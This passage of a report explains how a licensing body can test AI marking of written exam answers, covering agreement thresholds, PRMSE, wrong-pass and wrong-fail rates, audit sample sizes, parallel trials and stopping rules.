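Foltz, Rosenstein and colleagues (2018), in *Automated scoring of Critical Thinking in Accounting*, provide a rare example from a professional exam. They trained software on 300 to 400 marked answers from each of four sittings of CPA Canada's accountancy exam, then tested it on other answers. These averaged about 1,200 words.

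The software's total marks correlated with human totals at 0.75 to 0.79, compared with 0.67 to 0.78 between two people. But on individual criteria, the software exactly matched a person's mark 62% of the time on average, while two people agreed 67% of the time. A professional body whose exam requires candidates to reach a standard on each criterion should therefore test the software's marking of each one separately. The software predates today's LLMs, and some of the researchers worked for Pearson, whose scoring system they were testing.

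### Why the usual thresholds are not enough

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) sets out three thresholds that testers widely use. All three come from the 2012 framework by Williamson and colleagues, and Texas applies two of them to its school tests.

| Measure | Threshold | Problem it should reveal |
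|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa between AI and human marks | At least 0.70 | The AI often disagrees with people |
| Drop from the weighted kappa between two people | At most 0.10 | The AI is a much poorer match than a second person |
| Standardised mean difference | At most 0.15 in either direction | The AI is too generous or too harsh overall |

The last measure is:

standardised mean difference = (average AI mark − average human mark) ÷ standard deviation of the human marks

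Suppose two examiners agree with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.80, and the AI agrees with them at 0.72. The examiners' marks average 12.0 with a standard deviation of 4, and the AI's marks average 12.3. The drop in kappa is 0.08, and the standardised mean difference is 0.3 ÷ 4, or 0.075. This AI meets all three thresholds.

But the thresholds are not very demanding. The usual reason for choosing 0.70 is that a correlation of 0.70 accounts for about half of the variation in marks (0.70² = 0.49), which leaves half unexplained. Williamson and colleagues also wrote their guidelines for software that complements human marking in high-stakes tests, so an AI that marks alone needs stronger evidence.

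Casabianca and colleagues examine another measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It compares the AI's mark with an answer's "true" human mark, meaning the average it would get from a very large number of human markers:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between the AI's mark and the true human mark) ÷ (variance of the true human marks)

A PRMSE of 1 means the AI predicts the true human marks perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving everyone the average mark. Testers can estimate PRMSE if two people have marked some of the answers. The researchers found one question with a PRMSE of only 0.25, even though its weighted kappa of 0.86 and standardised mean difference of 0.01 both appeared excellent.

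They also tested how far poor marking of one question could change overall results. They used 11,532 pupils' answers to an English-language test and made the software's marks for a two-point question less accurate. In one version, weighted kappa fell from 0.90 to 0.74. That version would probably still have met all three thresholds, because two people's marks for the question correlated at only 0.82.

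On a shortened test, where the question was worth 2 of the 23 marks, this version gave 3.3% of pupils a different level than human marking would have. With the software's original marks, the figure was 1.2%. The test had four levels, so a licensing exam with a single pass mark might be less sensitive to errors on one question, but an AI would probably mark many questions in a licensing exam.

### Count wrong passes and wrong fails

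If the AI's marks are accurate enough, the body should deliberately insert AI errors among them and measure what share of them the checkers catch. It can then test how often the final marks lead to the wrong result.

Suppose an exam has ten answers, each worth 20 marks, and a candidate's score is the average of the ten. The AI gives half a mark too much on every answer, and the checkers accept its marks. If marks for a single answer have a standard deviation of 4, the standardised mean difference is 0.125, which meets the threshold. If the AI makes no other errors, weighted kappa is 0.99.

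The averages vary less than the marks for single answers, because candidates do well on some questions and badly on others. Suppose the averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. For 1,000 candidates, the half-mark shift would have these effects:

| Where the average candidate's correct score lies | Candidates who wrongly pass |
|---|---|
| At the pass mark | 99 |
| Two marks above it | 53 |
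| Four marks above it | 11 |

The AI is equally accurate in every row, but it causes nine times as many wrong passes when candidates cluster at the pass mark. If the tolerance is one mark, none of the AI's marks counts as a serious marking error, so even excellent checkers would have little reason to change them.

The body should report wrong passes and wrong fails separately:

wrong-pass rate = wrong passes ÷ candidates who should fail

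wrong-fail rate = wrong fails ÷ candidates who should pass

Suppose 800 of 1,000 candidates should pass, and the process wrongly passes 20 candidates and wrongly fails 4. It gets 97.6% of results right and has a wrong-fail rate of only 0.5%. But its wrong-pass rate is 10%, because 20 of the 200 candidates who should have failed passed and could get a licence.

The body also needs both rates separately for groups such as candidates who trained abroad. In a small exam, these figures may be too uncertain to show that the process is fair. If a test includes 60 candidates from a group and finds no wrong results among them, the group's true error rate could still be almost 5%.

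### How many scripts are enough?

Suppose senior examiners re-mark 300 randomly chosen scripts after the whole process has finished, and find no serious marking errors. The true remaining error rate is probably not zero, but it is unlikely to be high. If it is *p*, then:

chance of finding no errors in *n* scripts = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of scripts had serious errors, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none therefore supports an error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. To support a rate below 0.5%, the body needs 600 scripts without a serious error. If it finds none, it can estimate the upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of scripts checked.

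The body needs a larger sample if it finds any errors:

| Serious errors found | Scripts needed to support a rate below 1% | Scripts needed to support a rate below 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 600 |
| 1 | 475 | 950 |
| 2 | 630 | 1,260 |
| 3 | 775 | 1,550 |

A good process can easily fail the smallest of these tests. If its true rate of serious errors is 0.5%, a sample of 300 scripts will contain none only about 22% of the time. The body should plan for a larger sample and choose its size in advance, because the figures in the table would no longer apply if it kept adding scripts until the result looked good.

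These calculations assume that the scripts are independent. Ten answers from each of 30 candidates provide less information than 300 answers from different candidates, because a style that leads the AI to mismark one of a candidate's answers may lead it to mismark others.

A random sample contains few borderline candidates. If 10% of candidates are close to the pass mark, a sample of 300 will include about 30 of them. The body could re-mark extra scripts from this group and report the results separately.

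An exam with 200 candidates per sitting would need at least two sittings to supply scripts from 300 candidates. The body could combine sittings if it kept the same model, instructions and checking process, or it could run a joint test with similar bodies. If neither is possible, it could start with an AI audit, which requires less evidence.

### Run both processes side by side

The body should run the full new process alongside its existing one for at least one sitting, with the existing process deciding the results. A test on old scripts cannot show how checkers will behave when they have a deadline and hundreds of scripts to check. The trial should use the same checkers, screen, workload and pay as the live exam would.

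Suppose the existing process and the new one give different results for 40 of 1,000 candidates. A senior panel re-marks those candidates' scripts without knowing which process produced which result. It agrees with the existing process in 25 cases and with the new one in 15, so the new process made ten more wrong decisions.

But this is weak evidence that the new process is worse. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 15% of the time. A second sitting would provide more evidence and show whether the AI can mark new questions well.

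The panel should also re-mark a random sample of candidates for whom the two processes agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. It should look at who was affected as well. Ten extra wrong passes may worry a licensing body more than ten extra wrong fails, even though both add the same amount to the total number of errors.

Checkers in a trial may be less careful than usual because they know that their marks do not count, or more careful because they know that someone is studying them. This problem is hard to avoid, so for the first few live sittings the body could have people mark every borderline candidate's answers, and a random sample of the others, without seeing the AI's marks.

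### Decide in advance when to stop

Before it adopts the process, the body should write down the conditions for stopping it and name someone with the authority to delay results. Staff noticed the unusually high pass rate in the Royal Colleges of Physicians' 2023 exam but let the wrong results stand. A written rule would have made the warning harder to explain away.

A useful rule is to have senior examiners re-mark a random sample of finished scripts without seeing the earlier marks. Suppose the body accepts a remaining error rate of 1% and samples 400 scripts at each sitting. It must then decide how many serious errors in the sample would make it stop.

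| Stop if the sample contains at least | Chance of stopping if the true rate is 1% | Chance of stopping if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 errors | 37% | 99% |
| 7 errors | 11% | 96% |
| 9 errors | 2% | 85% |

Stopping at five errors would catch almost every serious decline, but would often interrupt a process that was working acceptably. Stopping at nine would rarely cause these false alarms, but would miss about one serious decline in seven. A licensing body might choose seven, because a false alarm wastes examiners' time while a missed problem could allow unsafe practitioners to practise.

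Other conditions should cover problems that this sample might miss:

- The supplier changes the model, or the body changes its instructions.
- The checkers' catch rate on seeded AI errors falls below an agreed level.
- The AI's average mark moves further from the average human mark on the same answers.
- The pass rate changes by more than the body can explain from the candidates and the questions.
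- The error rate for one group of candidates rises above the agreed limit.

Some of these conditions call for a pause and a new test, while others might mean re-marking the whole sitting. The body should keep a list of examiners who are available and have marked recently, in case it has to return to human marking.

### Did human marking ever have to pass these tests?

Supporters of AI marking can object that few exam bodies have tested their human markers this thoroughly, and that many human markers would do badly. In the CPA Canada study, two people gave an answer exactly the same total out of 30 in only 23% to 31% of cases. If existing marking leaves 3% of scripts with a serious error and an AI process leaves 2%, a body that won't adopt AI until that figure is 0.5% will keep the worse process.

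This is a good argument for using the same tests on both processes, but it does not justify skipping them. A body that has never tested its human marking does not know whether the error rate is 3% or 0.3%. Foltz and colleagues say of their own results that it is difficult to show that software marks better than people when human marks are the only standard. Reference marks from a senior panel partly solve this, because the body can compare both processes with them.

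Two marking processes with the same error rate may also differ in the harm they do, because an AI is more likely than a group of examiners to repeat the same mistake for similar candidates. The new process should therefore produce no more wrong passes and no more wrong fails than human marking in each important group of candidates.

A body can also require too much evidence. Runyon and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions measure only some aspects of clinical reasoning. If a body can't afford to keep marking written answers by hand, its alternative to AI may be an exam without written answers. An AI process that has matched human marking in a fair trial could then protect the public better than that exam would.
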